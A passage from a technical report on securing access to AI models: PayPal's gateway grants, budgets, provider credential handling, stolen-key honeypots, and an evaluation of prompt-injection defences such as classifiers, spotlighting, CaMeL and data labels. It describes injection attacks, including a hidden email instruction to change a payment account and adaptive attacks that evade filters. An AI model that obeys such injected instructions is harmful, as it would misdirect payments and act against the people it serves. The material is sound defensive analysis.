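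PayPal has a separate token-minting service for platforms that call models on behalf of users. A user signs in to the platform through the company's single sign-on system, which issues a signed identity token naming the user and the platform. The platform sends this token to the minting service, which verifies it, confirms that the platform is registered and active, and issues a new token for the gateway.

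This arrangement limits what a dishonest or compromised platform can do. The platform never chooses the user's name, so it cannot obtain a token for someone who has not signed in. It has no password of its own that could be stolen. The new token expires no later than the identity token, so a platform cannot extend its access by requesting one token after another. The gateway verifies the signature itself, without calling the minting service on every request.

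Platforms can attach tags to a token, such as the name of a workflow, and Sasidharan and colleagues state a rule for these: "Tags are attribution, never authority." A tag can determine which line of a report a request appears on, but it never gives access to another model or raises a limit. This is because the platform supplies the tags, and if `urgent` brought a larger budget, platforms could tag every workflow that way. The minting service also rejects tags that an administrator has not approved for that platform.

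A token can carry one kind of limit, a budget for a whole workflow across all its users. The minting service sets bounds on this budget and signs it. The gateway enforces it in addition to each user's own budget, so it can only restrict spending further.

### A grant for the invoice service

Once the gateway knows who is calling, it looks up what that caller may use. A full grant for the invoice service might read:

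```
service: spiffe://example.com/invoice-service
models: [small-1]
regions: [eu]
max_input_tokens: 20000
max_output_tokens: 1000
tools: [change_payment_record]
data_class: supplier-correspondence
requests_per_minute: 60
monthly_budget_usd: 300
```

The service may use one model, on servers in Europe, to process emails of moderate length and return short answers. It may include one tool definition in its requests. A service that only writes summaries would have an empty list of permitted tools, and the gateway would refuse any request from it that defined one.

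A gateway can't reliably determine how confidential a text is, so the company assigns each service a data class when it registers the service. The gateway then sends the service's requests only to endpoints that the company has approved for that class.

The last two lines are both needed because a rate limit stops one service from using up capacity that others share, but a service can stay below that limit all month and still run up a large bill. Envoy AI Gateway's *Usage-based rate limiting* makes the same distinction between controlling how fast a caller uses a model and capping the total.

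Many companies write the rules that apply such a grant as code. Open Policy Agent, the engine PayPal uses, has a language for this called Rego. A rule for the grant above could be:

```
package gateway.services
import rego.v1

default allow := false

allow if {
    grant := data.grants[input.service]
    input.model in grant.models
    input.region in grant.regions
    input.prompt_tokens <= grant.max_input_tokens
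    input.max_output_tokens <= grant.max_output_tokens
    every tool in input.tools { tool in grant.tools }
    grant.data_class in input.endpoint_data_classes
    input.requests_this_minute < grant.requests_per_minute
    input.spent_this_month_usd < grant.monthly_budget_usd
}
```

The gateway fills in everything that starts with `input`, and the rule permits the request only if every line holds.

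Suppose the service uses `small-1` to summarise an email. The prompt has 6,000 tokens, the answer may have up to 800, and the request defines `change_payment_record`. The gateway has picked a European endpoint approved for supplier correspondence. This is the service's twelfth request this minute, and the service has spent $212 this month. The request meets every condition, so the gateway obtains the provider's key and forwards the request.

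In the afternoon, a developer switches the service to `large-1` for an experiment. The request is otherwise the same as in the morning, but the line that checks the model fails, so `allow` keeps its default value of false. The gateway refuses the request without obtaining a key.

The default also helps when information is missing. If the gateway has no spending figure for the service, the last line has no value to compare, so Rego treats the whole rule as not satisfied and the default refuses the request. A rule that instead refused requests when spending exceeded the budget would let this one through.

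A service's name should not give it any rights. In Red Hat's demonstration, a developer could deploy an agent called `summarizer-everything`, but it would have access to nothing until someone added it to the policy. It also helps to set authentication, model access and rate limits in a single policy. According to agentgateway's documentation, if these are in separate policies for the same gateway, one can overwrite another even while the system reports both as active.

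### Who may use which model at PayPal

PayPal uses several layers of rules to control which people can use a model. The model must first be in the registry. An administrator can then restrict it to people who report to certain leaders, directly or indirectly, or exclude those people. Other rules open or close a model to whole business units, and each unit's administrators can switch a model off for their staff. A new model may be available only to named people until a set date.

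Each layer can only narrow what the layers above it allow, so a business unit cannot switch on a model that the platform's administrators have locked. Pilot programmes are an exception, because their own lists can determine access for participants. The rules name leaders rather than teams so that when a reorganisation moves a team to another leader, its access changes without anyone having to edit a policy.

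PayPal's gateway returns the same 404 error, with the message "model not found or not available", whether a model doesn't exist or the caller isn't allowed to use it. If the responses differed, a caller could try likely names and learn which models the company was testing in secret. The gateway also authenticates callers before it looks up the model, so an outsider cannot try names at all.

The drawback is that the developer who switched to `large-1` cannot tell whether the name is misspelled or the service lacks permission. The gateway logs the real reason, and an administrator can look it up.

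### Working out cost and budgets

PayPal's gateway calculates the cost of a request by multiplying the number of tokens of each kind by the price for that kind and adding up the results:

```
cost = Σ n_k × p_k
```

Here `k` is a kind of token, such as new input, input read from the provider's cache, or output. `n_k` is the number of tokens of that kind, and `p_k` is their price in dollars per million tokens, the unit providers use. One dollar per million tokens is one millionth of a dollar per token, so the sum is in millionths of a dollar.

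Suppose `small-1` costs $3 per million tokens of new input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output. The morning's email had 2,000 new input tokens and 4,000 cached ones, and the answer had 400 tokens.

| Kind of token | Number | Price per million | Cost in millionths of a dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 2,000 | $3.00 | 6,000 |
| Cached input | 4,000 | $0.30 | 1,200 |
| Output | 400 | $15.00 | 6,000 |
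| Total | 6,400 | | 13,200 |

The request cost $0.0132, or a little over a cent. (Some models charge more once a prompt passes a certain length, and PayPal's registry can store a second set of prices for that.)

The same arithmetic can also test the grant. If a bug made the service summarise one email ten thousand times, the requests would cost $132 at this price, and the monthly budget of $300 might not stop them. At the permitted 60 requests a minute, the service would spend about $48 an hour and use up a full month's budget in just over six hours. A daily limit of $20 would stop it after about 25 minutes, so the grant should probably have one.

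For budgets, PayPal's gateway calculates what share of a limit a person has used:

```
utilisation = (1/θ) × Σ c(u, m, ω)
```

The term `c(u, m, ω)` is what person `u` has spent on model `m` in the period `ω`, such as this month. The sum covers every model in the rule's scope, and `θ` is the limit in dollars. The gateway blocks a request if utilisation has reached 1 and the requested model is in that scope.

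Suppose a rule allows each clerk $50 a month on models tagged `large`. A clerk has spent $31 on `large-1`, $14 on `large-2` and $20 on `small-1`. Only the first two models have the tag, so the clerk has used $45 of the $50, a utilisation of 0.9. In PayPal's typical arrangement, this would trigger a warning email. After another $5 on either large model, the gateway would block both, but the clerk could keep using `small-1`.

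The gateway stores spending only by person, model and period, and adds it up when a request arrives. A new limit can therefore count earlier spending, even if its tag did not exist yet. If an administrator set a $30 limit on a new tag covering `large-2` and `small-1`, the clerk's utilisation would already be 34/30, and the gateway would block both models. A price change affects only later requests, because the gateway stores dollars rather than tokens.

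The formula doesn't enforce limits strictly, because the gateway records the cost of a request only when its answer ends, so requests still in progress don't count. A clerk who has spent $49 of a $50 limit could go well over it by starting a hundred expensive requests at once. This hardly matters for staff, but a program can start requests much faster.

PayPal's published budget rules cover people rather than registered applications. At PayPal, this formula would therefore apply to a clerk's question sent through a platform, but not to the invoice service's overnight work. Another company could use it for services by replacing the person `u` with a service.

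### A test of agent systems

Many systems that use language models have nothing like this grant. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) looked at systems in which one model-driven program, or agent, passes work to others. Both work at VotalAI, and their paper presents LLM Shield, a product the company sells that addresses the problems they describe.

They set a demanding standard. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and require that the agent still cannot exceed the authority someone gave it. From this they derive eight requirements:

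- Every agent's authority traces back to a person.
- An agent can pass on only narrower rights than its own.
- A credential works only for the program that received it.
- Credentials expire quickly.
- The system replaces keys automatically.
- Withdrawing a right takes effect promptly everywhere.
- A log that nobody can quietly alter links each action to the people and agents behind it.
- Something other than the model decides what to allow.

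Three popular frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, met none of these eight requirements by default. The authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, met one fully and five in part. Dantuluri and Sundi ran a test only on LangGraph, with a scripted program in place of a model. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the protocol's specification. The gaps are believable, since these frameworks are not presented as access controls, and Mellafe Zuvic independently reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph. The finer ratings are less reliable, because the paper's two tables rating the protocol disagree on three of the eight requirements.

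They also rated nine existing standards and tokens, including SPIFFE and token exchange, and found that none covered the whole list. For example, SPIFFE can identify the invoice service and token exchange can add the clerk's name, but neither determines whether the service may use `large-1`.

Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that checks every tool call against a narrow, signed token. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised agent with a broad bearer credential could reach all 8,100 actions in the test environment. With the broker, it could reach an average of 1.5. The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens they tried, and each decision took about 2.6 microseconds.

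These results show that the checks add little overhead, but they are weaker evidence that the broker would work in practice. The figure of 1.5 follows almost directly from the design, since each token listed only the actions that the agent's task needed. The difficult part is writing such a list for a real task, and the simulation generated its lists automatically. Dantuluri and Sundi have not yet connected the broker to any of the frameworks or tested it with a live model. They also report that a stolen token works if the thief can impersonate the token's program, so the broker depends on sound workload identities.

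### What a grant cannot express

In Dantuluri and Sundi's tests, the broker blocked the confused deputy attack, which they define as one where "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended". The broker checks only authorisation, so it presumably blocked the attack because the misuse they tried fell outside the token's list. It will allow an attacker to do anything on the list.

The invoice service's grant has the same limit. An email with a hidden instruction goes to the same model as an ordinary invoice, with the same tool definition and at about the same cost, so both requests satisfy every condition in the rule. A request for a short birthday speech would also satisfy them if a developer sent it with the service's credentials.

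The rule compares names and numbers, so it can't check whether a prompt serves the service's purpose. The company could use another model to judge the purpose, but the attacker's text would be in that model's input too and could cause it to judge wrongly. Red Hat advises that authorisation should never depend on a model's interpretation of a request.

The company can match permissions more closely to their purpose by splitting the service in two. One service would read emails and write summaries, with an empty tool list and no access to payment records. The other would update payment records and would never receive an email, only a supplier number and an account number entered by a clerk. A hidden instruction in an email could still spoil a summary or mislead the clerk who reads it, but the service that read the email could no longer change payment records directly.

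## Keeping and narrowing the keys to model providers

Once a gateway allows a request, it needs a credential that the provider will accept. In credential brokering, the service sends the gateway its own credential. The gateway then fetches the provider credential and attaches it to the outgoing request, without ever giving it to the service.

PayPal's gateway also keeps provider credentials out of its own files. Its registry contains only the names of secrets, and the gateway fetches their values from a managed secret store at runtime, using an identity the platform gives it. It also removes credentials from its request logs.

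The gateway can still use every provider's credentials, so it matters how much each of them allows.

### PayPal's four kinds of provider credential

PayPal's registry records which kind of credential each provider needs, and Sasidharan and colleagues list four kinds.

Some credentials are per-user. The gateway obtains a separate one for each person, so the provider can presumably tell people apart, and PayPal can withdraw one person's credential without affecting anyone else.

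For providers that rely on a corporate directory to check identities, the gateway uses an OAuth client-credentials grant. It signs in to the directory as an application, with no user present, and receives an access token, which it sends to the provider. The gateway usually has to store a secret to sign in, but it never sends that secret to the model provider.

For models hosted in a cloud, the gateway authenticates with its own workload identity, so it has no secret to store. The drawback is that the provider sees only the gateway, so the provider's limits apply to all the services together.

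For requests from registered applications, the gateway can use a short-lived credential that covers only the calling application. The invoice service would get one of these. A thief could use it only briefly and only to act as that application, so it is the safest of the four for a service that runs unattended.

### What providers let a customer restrict

Customers can divide an OpenAI account into projects and an Anthropic account into workspaces. Most restrictions apply to the project or workspace, not to an individual key.

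| Restriction | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Project or workspace | A key works in one project | A key works in one workspace, or in all those its owner can use |
| Models | A choice of models for each project | Rate limits for each model in a workspace |
| Endpoints | Permissions on each key | A scope on each federated token |
| Spending | A monthly limit for each project | A monthly limit for each workspace |
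| Network origin | A list of allowed addresses for a project or the whole organisation | A list of allowed addresses for the organisation |
| Lifetime | Federated tokens last at most an hour | Keys can expire after a few hours or never; federated tokens last from a minute to a day |

Two services in the same project share its budget, so a company that wants separate limits needs a separate project for each service. According to OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*, an organisation can create 2,000 projects by default. Anthropic's *Workspaces* gives a default maximum of 100 workspaces. Either limit is enough for a company with forty services.

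Some of OpenAI's defaults are looser than an administrator might expect. A new service account key can read and write everything in its project, and the creation form has no option to restrict it, so someone has to edit the key afterwards. A spending limit only monitors spending until someone turns on enforcement. Even then, according to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, spending can slightly exceed the limit before requests fail.

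Restricting a provider key to certain network addresses works well with a gateway, because the company only has to list the gateway's address. A thief elsewhere on the internet then can't use a stolen key. But OpenAI's *IP allowlist* explains that OpenAI checks the public address a request arrives from. If the gateway shares its public address with the company's other programs, as programs on an office network often do, the list admits all of them. A project's own list also replaces the organisation's list instead of adding to it. Anthropic's *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting* says the feature is only available on Enterprise plans, so smaller customers may not have it.

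Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), by contrast, offers models from several companies through a service called Bedrock and controls access with its general system of identities and permissions. AWS's *API keys* describes short-term keys, which last up to 12 hours, have the permissions of the person or program that generated them, and work only in the AWS region where they were generated. AWS recommends long-term keys, which can last from one day to forever, only for exploration. According to AWS's *API keys reference*, both kinds work only with Bedrock, so a thief couldn't use one to reach the rest of the customer's AWS account.

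In September 2025, AWS added conditions that let administrators control who can generate keys, which types they can generate, and how long the keys last (AWS, 2025). A company could presumably use these conditions to forbid long-term keys.

These settings are coarser than the gateway's grant, which can also depend on the kind of data a service handles. They are still worth using, because nothing else limits a thief who calls the provider directly with a stolen credential.

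### Federation in place of stored keys

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer workload identity federation, in which the provider accepts an identity that the customer's own platform issues, so the customer doesn't need to store a provider key.

In the setup that Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes, an administrator creates a service account at Anthropic, registers the platform that issues the program's identity tokens, and writes a rule connecting the two. The rule might let the gateway act as that service account if it presents a token that names the gateway and is signed by the company's Kubernetes cluster. When the gateway starts, it sends Anthropic a signed token from Kubernetes. Anthropic verifies the signature, checks the token against the rule, and returns an access token, which the gateway attaches to its requests until it has to get another.

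The access token's lifetime depends on both the rule and the identity token:

```
lifetime = min(lifetime set in the rule, 2 × time left on the identity token)
```

Anthropic also sets a minimum of 60 seconds. If the rule allows fifteen minutes but the identity token comes from SPIRE and has its default lifetime of five minutes, Anthropic's access token will last at most ten minutes. OpenAI's would last at most five, because an access token there never outlives the identity token behind it, according to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*.

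A rule that matches too many programs can undo much of the benefit. Both providers let a rule match the beginning of a program's name, so a rule for `system:serviceaccount:prod:*` would let every program in the `prod` group act as the invoice service. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* recommends matching exact values and giving each application its own service account.

A developer who sets up federation can also easily leave the old key in use. Anthropic's client software looks for a stored key before it tries federation, so if the developer forgets to delete the key from the service's settings, the service keeps using it and nothing appears to be wrong. Anthropic's guide *Authentication* warns that a permanent secret earlier in the chain is still a weakness.

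A gateway could use federation to get a separate provider credential for each calling service. The administrator would create a service account for each service and, for each account, a rule that accepts the gateway's identity. When forwarding a request from the invoice service, for example, the gateway would obtain that service's token. The provider could then apply separate limits to each service.

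In Amazon's cloud, a program that already has an AWS identity can generate short-term Bedrock keys as it needs them, which has much the same effect. Programs in Google's cloud can also call models without stored keys. PayPal runs its gateway there and reaches Gemini and some Claude models through Google's platform. The gateway presumably uses its workload identity to reach these models, since PayPal uses that identity for cloud-hosted models.

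### What one stolen credential is worth

Suppose a company has forty services like the invoice service, and a thief copies one provider credential. The company uses ten models and allows each service $300 a month, or $12,000 in total. The provider limits each service to 1.2 million input tokens and 60,000 output tokens a minute, which is what 60 requests of the largest size in the invoice service's grant would use. At the prices for `small-1`, a thief who used all of one service's allowance would spend:

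```
1.2 × $3 + 0.06 × $15 = $4.50 a minute
```

A key shared by all forty services would have forty times the allowance, so the thief could spend $180 a minute.

| What the thief copies | Models reachable | Money at risk | How the company stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key that all forty services share | All ten | $12,000 | Puts a new key in forty services, then disables the old one |
| The invoice service's own key | `small-1` | $300 | Disables one key |
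| A fifteen-minute token for the invoice service | `small-1` | $67.50 | Waits up to fifteen minutes |

The amounts for the two keys assume that the provider enforces the monthly limits and that the theft happens at the start of the month. Giving each service its own key reduces the loss to a fortieth and keeps the other thirty-nine services running, but it doesn't gain the company any time, because the thief would use up the budget in about 67 minutes in both cases. If a thief uses up the shared budget, the provider refuses requests from all forty services until the next month starts or someone raises the limit.

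Without an enforced limit, the losses continue until someone notices. In one day, a thief could spend $6,480 with the invoice service's key or $259,200 with the shared one.

An administrator can disable a key in Anthropic's console in moments and re-enable it later. But disabling a shared key stops forty services at once, so the staff may wait until every service has a new key, which could take days. A fifteen-minute token expires without anyone having to disable it. The $67.50 is the worst case if the thief can get only one token. It assumes the thief gets the token as soon as the provider issues it.

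Someone who steals a key may also get data. OpenAI's default service account key can read files in its project, and Anthropic's workspaces hold uploaded files and batches of requests. A shared key could expose what all forty services have uploaded.

### Ten seconds from theft to use

In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) describes how quickly thieves can act. He and a colleague run honeypots, which are decoy machines that attract attackers so researchers can study them. They placed files containing AWS credentials on these machines. The credentials passed AWS's identity check but had no permissions, and any attempt to use one set off an alert.

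Over six days in August and September 2026, six machines in Google's cloud took 53 of these credentials (the post also gives the number as 52). The thief's program searched for AWS credentials and the configuration files of AI tools such as Claude Desktop and Cursor. It pretended to be a series of AI companies' web crawlers, including xAI's GrokBot.

The post documents attempts to use Bedrock after two of the thefts. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of credentials and made 19 calls to Bedrock about ten seconds later. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels took one set and made one call, also about ten seconds later. AWS refused all 20 calls. Each was for Nova Micro, Amazon's cheapest text model, which suggests that the thief was checking whether the credentials worked. hrbrmstr thinks the thief may have wanted to resell them, use them directly or find out what else they could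 reach.

No practical rotation schedule is fast enough to stop a thief who needs only ten seconds. If a company replaces its keys every midnight and a thief takes one at nine in the morning, the thief has fifteen hours to use it. Even a fifteen-minute token stolen at a random moment has an average of seven and a half minutes left, 45 times as long as this thief needs.

Rotation can therefore block later calls but not the first. It would especially hurt a reseller, whose customers would be buying expired keys. To stop the first call, the company needs a restriction in place before the theft, such as an allowlist containing only the gateway's address. Brokering would also have made this thief's test fail, because the file would have contained an inbound credential that Bedrock wouldn't accept.

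The thief's speed can also help the defender. If a company leaves a decoy credential beside its real configuration files, a thief who tests it within seconds will set off an alert while the theft is still under way.

### Using a secret without reading it

Brokering also helps when the program that needs a secret can't be trusted with it. For example, a sidecar now keeps Hermes's keys out of the agent's sandbox. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) presents a broker that runs on the same machine as an agent and uses secrets on its behalf, with both model providers and other web services.

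The agent first opens a session, and the broker uses the operating system to identify the program that connected. The agent then requests permission for a specific action, such as calling one path on `api.example.com` with the secret named `OPENAI_API_KEY`. If the policy allows it, the broker returns a handle that works only in that session, for a limited time and a limited number of calls.

To use the handle, the agent sends the contents of its request with a sequence number, a timestamp and a value it has never used before, so that nobody can replay an old message. The broker checks these, then the destination, size and format of the request. It adds the secret and sends the request only after these checks. It removes any credentials from the reply before the agent sees it.

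CapSeal is even stricter with SSH, a protocol for running commands on remote machines. Its broker runs commands on the agent's behalf, and only if the command fits an approved template and the remote machine proves its identity. Many programs instead let an agent use an SSH key through a forwarding connection, which hides the key but still lets the agent log in wherever the key works.

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent its secrets directly. They used scripted prompts to ask for ordinary work, the secret itself, and actions outside the agent's permissions. With web requests, both other systems revealed the key every time, and CapSeal never did. All three systems completed every ordinary task. CapSeal added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to a web request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command.

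The result on web keys is convincing, mainly because an agent can't reveal a key it never had. None of the three systems revealed an SSH key or acted outside its permissions, so the other tests can't show whether CapSeal prevents either. CapSeal offers no protection against an attacker with full control of the machine, who could read the secret from the broker's memory.

Hiding a secret from an agent also doesn't stop an attacker from using the secret through the agent. If a hidden instruction in an email gets the invoice service to pay a thief's account, the payment request can still have a permitted destination and the right format, in which case the broker will add the bank's key and send the request.

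## Filtering prompts and separating instructions from untrusted text

The text of every request passes through the gateway, so a company could remove sensitive data or hidden instructions there. Removing data works fairly well. Filtering out instructions stops crude attacks, but an attacker who keeps revising the wording usually gets past the filter. A stronger defence keeps untrusted text away from the component that selects which tools to run, and most of that work has to happen inside the calling service.

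### Removing sensitive data

PayPal's gateway has a data-loss filter for uses that involve personal or payment data. Sasidharan and colleagues combine fixed pattern rules with a detection model that uses the surrounding words, because a date that is harmless in one email may be a customer's date of birth in another. The model runs inside PayPal's network, so it checks the text before any outside provider receives it.

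Suppose an email says "Call Anna Reed on 020 7946 0018". Each use has its own policy, which tells the filter to do one of three things:

| Action | What the provider receives | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Nothing | The service gets no answer |
| Redact | "Call [name] on [number]" | The model cannot use the missing details |
| Replace with surrogates | "Call Jane Moss on 020 7946 0992" | The gateway has to change the answer as well as the request |

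Redaction can remove information that a task needs. For example, a model cannot apply an age limit if the filter has masked the date of birth. The gateway can instead replace sensitive values with made-up ones, called surrogates, keep the originals until the request ends, and put them back into the answer. This works well for conversations, although a made-up date of birth would presumably still give the wrong age.

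The detection model is better at finding some kinds of data than others, so Sasidharan and colleagues say only that the filter reduces exposure.

The filter protects the company's data from the provider but does little to protect the payment records from a malicious email. Suppose an email contains a thief's account number, the filter replaces it with a surrogate, and the model proposes a payment change containing that surrogate. If the gateway restores values in tool calls as it does in other answers, the invoice service receives the thief's real account number and the thief gets paid, even though the filter worked as intended.

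### Looking for injected instructions

A gateway can also run an injection classifier, a program (usually a small language model) that estimates whether a text contains an attack. Companies like this approach because it covers every service at once without changes to their code.

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such detectors on pairs of webpages that were identical except that one contained an injected instruction. Most of the instructions came from real websites. The researchers, several of them at the AI company Perplexity, also trained their own small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard. The table gives results for pages in HTML, the code that browsers read. The share of missed attacks is calculated from the published accuracy figures.

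| Detector | Clean pages it flagged | Attacks it missed |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.35% | About 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.3% | About 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.0% | About 20% |

The small detector has an advantage here because it was trained on pages from the same collection. It flagged more clean pages, up to 7.4% of them, when they were in other formats.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1.35%, most flags will be false when attacks are rare. Suppose the invoice service receives 10,000 emails a month and ten contain an injected instruction. At the rates in the table, BrowseSafe-Guard would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 135 harmless emails, so only about one flag in fifteen would be a real attack. GPT-6 Astra would flag about 1,430 harmless emails. If the gateway blocks every flagged email, it will block ordinary invoices from suppliers. If staff review the flagged emails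 instead, they may stop checking carefully after many false alarms.

A classifier also adds a delay, and there is little published evidence on how long. PayPal's median of 4 milliseconds covers only the gateway's core work. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report less than 5 milliseconds in internal tests at the security company SentinelAI, but their screen checks only the user's short opening message, for suspicious links, known override phrases and unusual text. A classifier that reads a whole email with its attachments would presumably take longer. The provider cannot start until the classifier has finished, unless the gateway runs both at once and holds back the answer until the check is complete.

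A model that can detect injected instructions may still follow them, so a company can't assume that a good detector would also make a safe assistant. Chen and colleagues also gave most of the models ordinary tasks on the same pages, and some followed instructions that they had identified as injections when asked to look for them.

### Attackers who adapt

Developers usually test a filter on a fixed collection of attacks, but a real attacker can revise an attack after seeing the result. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used attacks revised like this to test twelve published defences, including four filters. In their main attack on the filters, a language model proposed variations of an injected instruction, and a program scored them and developed the best ones further.

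The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth filter, PIGuard. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, who found hundreds of further attacks that worked against the filters.

One successful attack was written like an office memo about a new company policy, which required anyone who rescheduled a meeting to log the change by deleting a certain temporary file. Nothing in it told the model to ignore its instructions. A filter strict enough to catch it would also raise false alarms on many genuine memos.

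The attack program received each filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. A fraudster emailing the invoice service would not receive these, but could practise on a copy of any publicly available filter and send only the version of the email that gets past it.

Tests in 2026 had similar results. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) covers about ten defences for agents that use websites. Adapted attacks compromised the agents about 92% of the time on average. With one defence, SnapGuard, the rate rose from 15.9% for fixed attacks to 80.6% for adapted ones. Chen and colleagues also adapted the injections in their collection to target agents rather than detectors. The original injections succeeded on only a few percent of tasks, while the adapted ones succeeded 79% of the time on average.

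Filters work better when the text to block is known in advance. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks meant to make a model disclose protected information. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, the strongest after about 250 rounds. With a filter on the model's output, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. A gateway could use a filter like this to stop known secrets from leaving, but not to catch thieves' account numbers, because it has no list of them.

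Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attacks. That seems a good enough reason to run one, as long as nobody gives a service more authority because it has a filter.

### Asking the model to rank its instructions

The role tags described earlier are the most common way to separate instructions from data. Providers train models to give the system's instructions the most weight and tool output the least. This does not guarantee separation, because all the text still reaches the same model, and Ye and colleagues found that wording can outweigh a tag.

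Developers have tried to strengthen the separation. Spotlighting marks some of the text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted passages. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model does not lose track of it. Others train a model on examples of attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested all three ideas on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks:

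| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Sandwiching | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, a specially trained model | 2% | 96% |

The attack that got past sandwiching presented the malicious steps as necessary to complete the user's task. Repeating the task did not help, because the model was already working on it.

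Current models resist attacks much better, though far from perfectly. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that the most robust model tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% with the largest budget. A company that handles a few hundred emails a week might never meet an attacker this persistent, but one that pays large invoices automatically should probably expect to, since each query costs little and a single success could pay for all of them.

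### A planner that never reads the email

The alternative is to design the program so that a fooled model can't do much harm. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed using two models, one that can act but never reads untrusted text and one that reads it but cannot act. Debenedetti and colleagues developed this into a system called CaMeL in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and tests it with newer models.

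Suppose the invoice service uses CaMeL and a clerk asks, "What did supplier S-1042 send today?" The first model, the planner, receives only this question and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program, which might look like this:

```
email = get_latest_email("S-1042")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise this email.", email)
show_clerk(summary)
```

An interpreter then runs the program, which fetches the email and passes it to the second model, the reader. The email contains a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank account, and the reader might follow it. But the reader has no tools and can only return text, and the program has no line that changes a payment record. The planner wrote the program before anything opened the email, so the email cannot add a step.

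The next day, the clerk says that the supplier is switching banks and asks the service to update its record from the latest email. The planner now writes:

```
email = get_latest_email("S-1042")
account = ask_reader("What is the new account number?", email)
change_payment_record("S-1042", account)
```

This time the attacker can target the data flow, as in the earlier example, by getting the wrong account number into a call that belongs in the program. CaMeL therefore relies on the interpreter, which records where each value came from:

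| Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| `"S-1042"` | The clerk's request |
| `email` | The mailbox, and therefore anyone who can email the company |
| `account` | The email, through the reader |

Before the interpreter runs a tool call, it checks these records against a policy. The company might require that a new account number come from the clerk or from a list of confirmed accounts. The interpreter would then refuse this call, however convincing the email was. (CaMeL's developers call the records "capabilities", a word with an older meaning in computer security.)

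### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

The main published figures come from *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks while under attack, compared with 84% for the same model without it, and no attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. Tallam and Miller cite an earlier task-completion figure of 67%. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, so the invoice request that cost 1.3 cents in the earlier example would cost roughly 3.7 cents.

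AgentDojo has become less informative since then. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran a multi-agent version of it, and GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL. They warn against concluding that the model is immune, because these attacks are fixed and stronger ones have succeeded against every frontier model in a large competition.

CaMeL still prevents newer models from completing some tasks. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, it reduced the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures happened because the planner had to settle on a program without access to the data. If a clerk tells the invoice service to "deal with whatever the supplier wants", the right steps depend on the supplier's email, which the planner must not read. Developers also have to document the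 exact format of each tool's output, because the planner needs it in advance.

Somebody also has to write a policy for each tool that sets which data it may accept. Tallam and Miller expect these policies to become inconsistent in companies with hundreds of tools. They suggest matching the checks to each tool's risk, so that listing calendar events needs only a basic check while a bank transfer needs extra approval. This seems sensible for a first version. The invoice company could write a strict policy for `change_payment_record` and leave the rules for reading calendars until later.

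Some attacks remain possible even with good policies. False content can pass through as ordinary data. If an email contains a false claim that the supplier's bank will telephone to confirm a password, the reader may include it in the summary and the clerk may believe it. Untrusted data can also affect which of the planner's allowed steps the program takes. If the program sends a reminder when an invoice is overdue and does nothing otherwise, the content of the email can determine whether it sends one.

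Peters-Gill and colleagues also acknowledge a gap in the interpreter's records. Suppose a program starts with `safe = True` and changes it to `False` if the reader finds a new bank account. If an attacker gets the reader to answer "no", `safe` stays `True`. The interpreter may then treat the value as trusted, even though the email determined it.

### Labels that follow the data

Costa and colleagues took a different approach in 2025 with Fides, which attaches labels to data and checks them before each tool call. The agent doesn't need a complete plan in advance. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, use similar labels and give a compact rule for combining them:

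```
(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))
```

`R` is the set of people or systems that may receive the data, and `t` is how far the company trusts it. When a model reads something new, its conversation keeps only the recipients allowed by both labels, and the lower of the two levels of trust. For the invoice service, this might work as follows:

| What the model has read | Who may receive the result | Trust |
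|---|---|---|
| The clerk's question | Accounts staff and the supplier | Trusted |
| The supplier's email as well | Accounts staff and the supplier | Suspicious |
| A confidential ledger as well | Accounts staff only | Suspicious |

After the second step, a policy can stop the model from changing payment records. After the third, it can also stop the model from emailing the supplier, and in both cases nobody has to recognise an attack for the check to work.

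Labels of this kind never become less restrictive, so after the agent reads one email, it can't do anything for the rest of the conversation that requires trusted data. Fides can avoid some of these restrictions by hiding untrusted values from the planning model.

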